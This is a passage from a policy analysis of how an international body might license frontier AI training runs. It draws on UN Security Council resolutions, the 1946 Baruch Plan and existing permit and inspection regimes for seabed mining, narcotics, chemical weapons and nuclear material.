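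The Council's next law of this kind dealt with dangerous technology, which makes it a closer precedent for AI. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also account for related materials, protect them physically, police its borders and control exports, with penalties for violations. Governments were protective of their existing treaties, and the Council specified that the resolution would not alter rights and duties under the three main weapons treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA. All 15 members voted in favour, but the text "was not easily adopted", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

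The legal case for these resolutions starts from the Charter's wording. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", and Article 41 leaves the choice of measures open. Neither limits the Council to one country or one emergency. A terrorist network has no fixed territory, and a treaty against it might take years to negotiate and still leave gaps wherever a state declined to join. Musmeci (2023) adds that the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consider how the parties to a treaty have applied it, so general resolutions that states have since accepted help to show what Article 41 permits. This argument would be weaker for AI, because the acceptance Musmeci describes is in counter-terrorism and states have not yet accepted any comparable orders about AI.

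Critics reply that international law normally depends on consent, and that 15 governments should not legislate for all the others. At a panel in 2004, the lawyer Georges Abi-Saab said that the Council's actions need some basis in the Charter. The Council can make states respect a ceasefire line, for example, but cannot turn that line into a legal border where the border is contested. *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (Chesterman, 2006), a report on that panel, concludes that the qualities that make the Council good at policing make it bad at legislating. It was built to act quickly in a crisis, with few members and little consultation. It also has a very small staff and depends on states for information, which would be a serious weakness if it had to judge whether a frontier model was safe.

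Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, takes a position between the two. He rejects the idea that the Council has acquired a general power to legislate, but he considers the existing resolutions binding. He finds that the Council has largely stopped passing such resolutions in the past decade. Rivalry between its members makes new ones difficult to pass. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, and a competing Russian draft failed the following month.

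No court has the job of reviewing every Council decision, but the Council's power has limits. According to Chesterman, the Assembly can censure it, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion or use its control of the UN budget. States could also refuse to comply if the Council stretched its powers too far. National and regional courts are a further check. Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, cites European rulings that found some of the Council's enforcement actions inconsistent with international law. In the best-known case, the EU's highest court in 2008 annulled European rules that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, partly because he had no chance to answer the evidence against him. If a Council committee refused Fennmark a licence without giving reasons, the company could try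 a similar challenge.

These precedents would support a different rule from the one in the example. Using Resolution 1540 as a model, the Council could order every state to prohibit companies from training large models without permission from a national regulator. A committee in New York would collect reports on the new laws. Like the committees that the Council set up in 2001 and 2004, it would not decide individual cases.

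Copying the wording of Resolution 1540 would also leave a gap. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition would exclude a government laboratory, and might exclude Fennmark if its government formally authorised the run.

### Permits from the Council: Iraq and Iran

The Council has twice run systems in which its members approved transactions one by one. Both applied to a single country under sanctions.

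After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with it and created a committee of all 15 members to oversee the ban. In 1995 the Council set up the oil-for-food programme, under which Iraq could sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The money went into a UN-controlled account. Suppliers' governments submitted contracts to the UN, and the committee decided on them by consensus, so any member, including an elected one, could put a contract on hold. The United States placed most of the holds, usually because it feared the goods could have a military use, and by 2002 the holds covered contracts worth more than $5 billion.

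In May 2002 the Council drew up a list of goods with possible military uses, and contracts for anything else no longer needed the committee's approval. A threshold for AI training runs would likewise save reviewers' time for the riskiest cases. The programme closed in November 2003, after the American-led invasion. It showed that a permit system can be slow and strict about one danger and still miss another. In 2005 an independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit surcharges and kickbacks from companies in the programme.

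The procurement channel for Iran was narrower. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which the Council endorsed in Resolution 2231. States needed approval to supply Iran with certain nuclear goods, or with ordinary goods that also had nuclear uses. They also needed it to provide related training, finance or investment, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Council decided "in advance and on a case-by-case basis" (United Nations, 2016), on the recommendation of a commission of the parties to the deal.

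By July 2017 states had submitted 18 proposals. The Council had approved 12, three were pending, and states had withdrawn the other three. According to a United Nations (2017) presentation, the time from submission to the Council's decision was 46 calendar days. At that pace, if Fennmark applied on 1 March, it would have an answer in mid-April. According to a United Nations (2018) report on the commission's working group, 13 proposals came from only three states, and IAEA representatives observed one of the group's seven meetings. Another United Nations report records a recommendation to refuse a proposal, but withdrawals seem to have been more common than refusals.

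This is some evidence that a small international body can handle permits at a reasonable speed when it has few applications. A threshold high enough to cover only frontier models might produce a similar number of applications. But reviewers of a training run would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not yet exist, which is harder than checking who will use a pump and for what. They would also need protection from governments that want to delay a rival's project. Under the consensus rule used for Iraq, a state could have held up Fennmark's run just to help its own companies.

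The channel controlled Iran's legal purchases but not its activities at home. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments. The IAEA later reported that Iran had exceeded the agreed stockpile of enriched uranium nearly 50 times over, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

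The end of the channel shows how states can design a procedure that a veto cannot block. Under Resolution 2231's "snapback" procedure, a party to the deal could notify the Council that another party was in "significant non-performance". The notification came after a dispute process that could last up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days after the notification unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, but it could not use its veto to stop them from returning.

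Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, as Mishra (2025) reported for UN News. Nine members voted against and two abstained. The 30 days ran out, and the three European governments declared the earlier sanctions resolutions back in force.

China, Iran and Russia called the procedure invalid and held that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, the date set in its text. They and the Europeans were still exchanging letters about this in December. The channel had closed under either view, and the Secretary-General's report shows that nobody had submitted a new proposal to it in the preceding six months.

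States could use the same device for AI by agreeing that each licence would lapse unless the Council voted to renew it. Any permanent member could then end a licence by vetoing its renewal, but could not use its veto to keep a licence in force. A permanent member could still veto the arrangement itself. Iran accepted its restrictions in exchange for relief from sanctions, and Iraq accepted its programme while under a near-total embargo, but the Council has no such leverage over its permanent members.

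### A new treaty

States could try to give the UN a licensing power by amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the Assembly must adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council. It then binds all members, even those that opposed it. Members have amended the Charter a few times. In December 1963 they agreed to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15, and the change took effect in August 1965. But any of the five permanent members could block an amendment on AI, just as they could block a Council resolution, and an amendment would take longer.

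A separate treaty does not legally require any particular state's consent. Its parties could create a licensing body, define which training runs need a licence and let the body decide by majority vote, with no veto.

Negotiators would first agree on a text, often at a conference called by the Assembly. Governments would then sign it. Signing most treaties of this kind signals an intention to join, and a signatory should not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The full obligations begin only after the state ratifies the treaty, which often requires a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present.

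The negotiators also choose the conditions for entry into force. The Charter needed ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories, which it received within four months of its signing in June 1945. Such conditions can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not. An AI treaty with the same kind of clause would let any named state block the whole system. If negotiators required only a few ratifications from any states, licensing could start sooner, but perhaps without the countries where the largest training runs take place.

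Even willing governments might take too long to agree on a treaty. States negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for 12 years, and another 12 passed before it entered into force in 1994. A white paper by the United Nations (2024) contrasts the pace of AI with the "relatively slow processes" by which states create new international law. Negotiators could leave technical details, such as the size of training run that needs a licence, to a body able to change them without a new treaty, but states would then have to accept future limits that nobody can yet specify.

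A licensing treaty would bind only the states that consent to it. Suppose the country where Fennmark has its offices joins the treaty, but the country with the data centre does not. The first country must forbid Fennmark to start the run without a licence, and can punish it if it does. The second has no duty to switch off the chips. If Fennmark moved its offices there as well, the run could lawfully begin without UN approval. The parties to the treaty could refuse to trade with the host country or ask the Security Council to order it to comply, but that order would again be subject to the veto.

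## The 1946 plan for a UN authority to license atomic energy

The closest precedent for a licensing treaty is a plan the United States proposed in 1946, the year after it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the plan, a new international authority would have run the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry and licensed the rest. States debated the plan at the UN into 1948 but never adopted it.

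In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a UN commission, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which could only make recommendations. To prepare an American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. After seven weeks the group set out its design in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

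### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants concluded unanimously that the first plan they considered could not provide security. States would have kept their own atomic industries, promised not to make bombs and admitted international inspectors. But much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended to do with it.

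Inspection also posed severe practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium separation plant against theft would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments. They doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. Governments would resent the intrusion, and any that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

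Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, carry out the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they meant to do with the ore. Inspectors would still have to look for secret mines and plants, but they would no longer have to judge motives.

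States could write a similar rule for AI by allowing only an international laboratory to carry out training runs above a set size. If Fennmark then started its run on 1 March, inspectors would only need to find out how large the run was. But Fennmark could not get a licence for the run, however careful its plans were.

### The line between dangerous and safe work

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after minor changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building a weapon from the result. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it was only the first of these steps. This definition was workable because nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. The consultants wrote that control would have been vastly more difficult if common materials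 such as clay or iron could also have been used.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors as safe. It also classed power reactors as safe, with some supervision, if their fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. It estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

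A state that wanted a research reactor would submit its design to the Authority. The Authority would approve the design or suggest improvements, then issue a licence and lease the fuel to the state. The licence and lease would give the Authority's staff the right to visit, and they could also offer engineering advice. If the Authority suspected illegal work at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access.

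Denaturing proved to be a weak point. Soon after the State Department published the plan in March, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, convened scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the plan from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, states that denaturing cannot make fuel unusable for weapons. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous to move and wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it, but if the Authority had discovered the mistake late, it would have had to withdraw licences for reactors that states had already built. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it licensed models because of a safeguard that later failed.

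### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the basic structure. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and the power to license all others. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had.

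Baruch's main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, the consultants had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate penalties. Baruch also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

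Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work? | The Authority | The Authority, as owner or manager | States, which may not make weapons |
| Who needs a licence? | States doing safer atomic work | States and companies doing safer atomic work | Nobody |
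| When do the American bombs go? | At a stage to be negotiated | After the controls are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator? | Other states, warned early enough to act | States, under penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, with the Council's veto intact |

The three months would start when the convention took effect, and its parties would have six months to pass their laws. Gromyko insisted that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

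According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he later explained the order of his proposals by arguing that states had to decide what they were prohibiting before they could sensibly control it. He called the American plan a scheme for an international trust in which American monopolies would give the orders. He also complained that it had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. The complaint was reasonable, since his country had territory to survey and the known plants were in the United States.

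The Soviet position softened during 1946. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that at the end of July Gromyko said inspection mattered much less than the Americans claimed, but that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

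### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) wrote that the report recommended a treaty and an agency to inspect, license and manage atomic activities, and called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the Council never adopted it.

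In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report. By then the plan no longer had any real chance of adoption, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. In 1948 the United States, backed by a majority of the Commission, proposed suspending the Commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts that the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. In 1957 states founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency.

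### Why the plan failed

The order of disarmament and control was a problem for both sides. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not give up its bombs without adequate controls. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its mineral resources while its rival was still armed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process with little loss. The consultants had left the timetable to negotiators because they thought it would affect whether states accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. They were probably right, but the plan failed because states did not accept it.

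The formal veto attracted more attention. Kihss called it the only major point of disagreement, which was too optimistic because Gromyko was still asking for a convention banning atomic weapons. The veto may have mattered less than either side claimed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if the system broke down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war. Other states could have made that threat without a vote in the Security Council.

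Secrecy made trust harder to build, even though the United States had only partly kept its secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme, so the Americans meant to release what they knew in stages. Soviet spies had already undermined the security of the American project, according to work by Toby Ord that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

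A fourth explanation is that Stalin was never going to agree. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons. Gromyko had reasons to present Soviet policy as realistic, but the timing of the programme supports his account. The Wilson Center finds that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but this does not show that he wanted them to succeed.

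American sincerity is also open to doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union. The American stockpile kept growing throughout the negotiations. But they find every indication that the consultants who wrote the original plan believed in it.

They judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This seems right, because a compromise on the veto would have left Stalin's bomb programme and the American stockpile in place. They caution, however, that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

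### Which conditions of 1946 hold for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's main lesson for powerful technologies is that governments may seriously consider radical plans if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis, as when the United States formally offered to hand its most powerful weapon over to an international body. They also find that such support can be fleeting and cynical, that technical experts can shape policy but may be politically naive, and that governments mostly muddle through. They warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, thinks the comparison is useful even where the two differ, partly because it shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI.

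AI resembles atomic energy in 1946 in that it has both civilian and military uses, its science is moving quickly, and rival powers fear falling behind. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that relations between the great powers were less hostile than in the early Cold War and that governments knew more about one another. Both differences would make an agreement easier.

No state has a monopoly on AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb in 1946. That monopoly gave the United States something to offer, but it also gave its rivals reason to suspect that any agreement would preserve its lead. The leading AI developers are now split mainly between the United States and China, which could make agreement easier. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once both superpowers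 were vulnerable to each other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

A stable balance may be harder to reach with AI. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so a state would have less reason to accept a limit. They also think nuclear supply chains are easier to control than AI supply chains without disrupting industry. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but far more businesses depend on them.

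AI has not caused anything like the destruction of Hiroshima. Incidents such as the Hugging Face escape have alarmed governments, but people disagree about how much worse a future failure could be. A disaster might reduce that disagreement, although the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946.

The most important difference for licensing is who owns the technology. Governments controlled the atomic programmes of the 1940s, and there was no commercial nuclear power industry. Companies own most frontier models and sell them to very many customers. An authority that took over all frontier training would have to buy out or close a working industry, so negotiators would be tempted to keep the licences from the 1946 plan and drop the international ownership. But the consultants proposed licences only for safer work, and thought even these depended on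 the Authority running the dangerous plants. If Fennmark could train a dangerous model under licence, inspectors would again have to work out what a company or its government intended by a legal activity. That problem led the consultants to propose international ownership.

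## How international permits and inspections work in other fields

States never adopted the 1946 plan, but they have built other systems to ration or inspect activities across borders. Five of them cover seabed mining, narcotic drugs, chemical weapons, nuclear material and civil aviation. They differ most in who can refuse permission.

People who want international controls on AI often cite such systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a way to stop large training runs worldwide and draw partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes. *International AI Institutions* cautions that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. The founding treaties of these five systems date from 1944 to 1993, so they are better evidence of which designs work than of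 what governments would accept today.

### Seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, is the closest thing to a global licensing body. It controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, where companies hope to collect nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Its power comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which calls this seabed "the common heritage of mankind". Under the treaty text in the Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), no state or company may claim any part of this seabed, and the Authority acts for humanity as a whole.

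To apply, a company needs a sponsoring state that has joined the Convention and either gave the company its nationality or controls it. The company submits a plan of work, the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews it, and a Council of 36 states decides. An approved plan becomes a contract that gives the company exclusive rights to explore an area, usually for 15 years. An applicant seeking to explore for nodules normally has to offer an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for developing countries or for its own future mining company, the Enterprise.

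The Council can refuse a plan, but the rules make refusal harder than approval. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining rules, the Council must accept the Commission's recommendation to approve a plan unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. If the Council does not decide within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Under the same rule for AI, Fennmark would get its licence if the experts supported it and governments could not agree. States that worried more about dangerous models than about delay would want an undecided application to count as refused.

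The Authority may inspect any installation used for mining in its area, and contractors send it annual reports. The sponsoring state must also make sure its company obeys the rules. If the company causes damage anyway, the state is not liable as long as it took all necessary and appropriate measures.

Since 2001 the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts, one of which the holder later gave up, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Nobody has yet applied to it for permission to mine commercially. The Council has spent years writing the rules for commercial mining and failed again to finish them in July 2026, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause. Many contractors are spending less on exploration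 than planned and blame the missing rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). States agreed to this permit system before there was any industry to regulate, whereas an AI authority would have to write its rules while companies were already training models.

The Authority has also found it difficult to investigate the companies that hold its contracts. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked 21 contractors about possible breaches, and all replied that they had none to report. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Both are subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. These were the first contentious proceedings before the Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process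 and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain to the two companies the procedure that had led to the inquiry, but it did not decide who was right.

Two days later the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract for five years. Several members said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. An AI authority would face similar constraints in withdrawing a licence. Fennmark could demand to know the accusations against it and challenge the procedure in court, perhaps while its training run continued.

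#### The American challenge

The United States never joined the Convention. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as a stopgap while states negotiated. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin holds the two that remain. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no permits for commercial mining.

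The law was largely dormant until April 2025, when President Trump issued *Executive Order 14285* (2025), which directed NOAA to speed up its licensing. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 NOAA began to allow companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. The subsidiary did so the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Its sister companies hold contracts from the Authority for part of that area, so the corporate group is asking a government outside the international system for permission to mine there.

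In November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had certified the company's separate exploration application in May. Certification means NOAA considers the applicant qualified and its plans sufficient, but it is not yet a licence. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

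Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría count at least seven that have sent NOAA about a dozen applications since April 2025. In the main nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, American claims and applications cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts. Applications outside the Authority's system also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority holds in reserve.

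The American government considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, which every state may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. This is clearly true for the Convention's parties, but for a non-party such as the United States it depends on whether the Convention's mining rules have become customary law. The United States can reply that it has rejected those rules since 1982. In July 2026 members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an opinion. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle, but members could not agree and will discuss it again in 2027.

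The 1994 agreement changed the mining rules largely to satisfy developed countries, but the US Senate has still not approved the Convention. The Authority's members still allow for the United States to join. They elected Italy to the Council in July on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if that happened.

The Authority cannot stop a company that holds only an American permit. But the Convention forbids the Authority's members to recognise rights to minerals acquired outside the system, which could make the metal harder to process or sell. It would be harder to put similar pressure on an AI developer, which can use a model at home or offer it online without shipping anything through a foreign port. Fennmark could also copy The Metals Company by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside the licensing treaty and applying there.

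### Narcotic drugs

An international board oversees how much of each narcotic drug a country may obtain, and national authorities decide which companies may make or trade it. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 sets out these rules, which cover morphine, oxycodone, cocaine and many other substances. States began to use binding estimates of their drug needs under a 1931 treaty.

Each year governments send the International Narcotics Control Board estimates of how much of each narcotic drug they will need for medicine and science. The Board's 13 members are independent experts elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Board can question an estimate before confirming it. If a government sends none, the Board sets a figure, even for a country that has not joined the treaty. Under a 1972 amendment, it can also publish its own estimate if it disagrees with a government's.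 A government that runs short can submit a supplementary estimate during the year.

The estimates limit what a country may manufacture and import. Suppose a country estimates that its patients need 100 kg of morphine, makes none and has imported 95 kg by October. If a wholesaler then orders another 10 kg from abroad, the exporting country should not allow the shipment until the importing government has raised its estimate. The limit also takes into account exports, stocks and drugs used to make other drugs.

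Each shipment needs two permits. The importing country's authority issues an import permit, and the exporting country's authority issues an export permit after seeing it. A copy of the export permit travels with the goods, and the importing authority then confirms how much arrived. Governments also send the Board trade statistics, so it can compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports without putting inspectors in factories. If the Board finds that a country has received too much of a drug, it can notify other states, which must then stop exporting the drug there for the rest of the year unless there is a supplementary estimate or an urgent medical need.

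This system works well for keeping legal drugs out of illegal trade, but its limits depend on governments making sensible estimates. The United States obeyed the system and still had an opioid epidemic, because its own drug agency kept raising the amount of oxycodone that companies could make. Many poor countries, by contrast, estimate and import so little morphine that patients with cancer or severe injuries go without it. The system also has little effect on people who never ask for permission, such as illegal opium growers in Afghanistan and Myanmar.

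States could ration training compute in a similar way. Each would have an annual allowance, and its regulator would decide whether Fennmark's run could use part of it. The international body would not need to see Fennmark's plans or judge its model. The Board can roughly estimate how much morphine a country needs from its number of patients, but there is no comparable way to estimate how much AI training a country needs. A government in a technological race would have every reason to ask for more. A national total would also not show whether one company was using most of it to train a single dangerous model.

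### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses, so it also applies to a large civilian industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance.

The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The treaty also bans making or keeping any other toxic chemical as a weapon. This broader ban mattered for the Novichok nerve agents, which the parties added to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The agent was already illegal as a weapon at the time of the attack,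 but its makers had no specific duty to declare it as a scheduled chemical. A compute threshold for AI might need a similar catch-all clause to cover dangerous models trained below it.

The treaty allows a state to hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Most production must take place at a single small facility, whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each. A few other laboratories may make smaller amounts. The national government approves all these sites, and tells the OPCW about a new production facility at least 180 days before it opens. The government does not need international approval, but it must stay within the treaty's limits.

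Companies that work with the other chemicals declare their activities to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Their duties grow with the quantity they handle. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must file a declaration if it handles more than one tonne a year, and inspectors may visit if it handles more than ten. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. Inspectors compare the plant's records and equipment with its declaration. The OPCW carries out about 240 such industrial inspections in a normal year.

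These visits go only to declared sites. To find hidden ones, the Convention lets any party ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The accused state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets, but it must then find another way to show that it is complying.

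No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect more than a quarter of a century ago. A government that did so would have to make its suspicions public, might reveal how its spies obtained the information, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. It might also be challenged in return. The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but no one can measure how much. A major power might not always comply with a request. The American law that implements the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception.

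The Convention's main achievement is that, by July 2023, states had destroyed, under international supervision, all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. Inspectors could account for what Syria had shown them, but had no complete list of what it was hiding. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

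AI inspectors would have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres. They also could not rely on quantities in quite the same way, because developers can do more each year with the same amount of compute, whereas a tonne of a nerve agent is as dangerous today as it was in 1997.

### Nuclear material

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant applies for a licence from the national regulator, not from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends experts to review a plant or regulator when a government invites them, but it cannot order a reactor to close. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" sometimes have in mind an organisation with more power than the IAEA has.

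The IAEA's main power is to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its safeguards system, a state agrees to let the Agency inspect. It then declares its nuclear material, describes the design of each facility and keeps accounts of all material that enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements and take samples. They also seal containers and install cameras so that they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit.

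The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how closely to inspect nuclear material. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for some loss during manufacture.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
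| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

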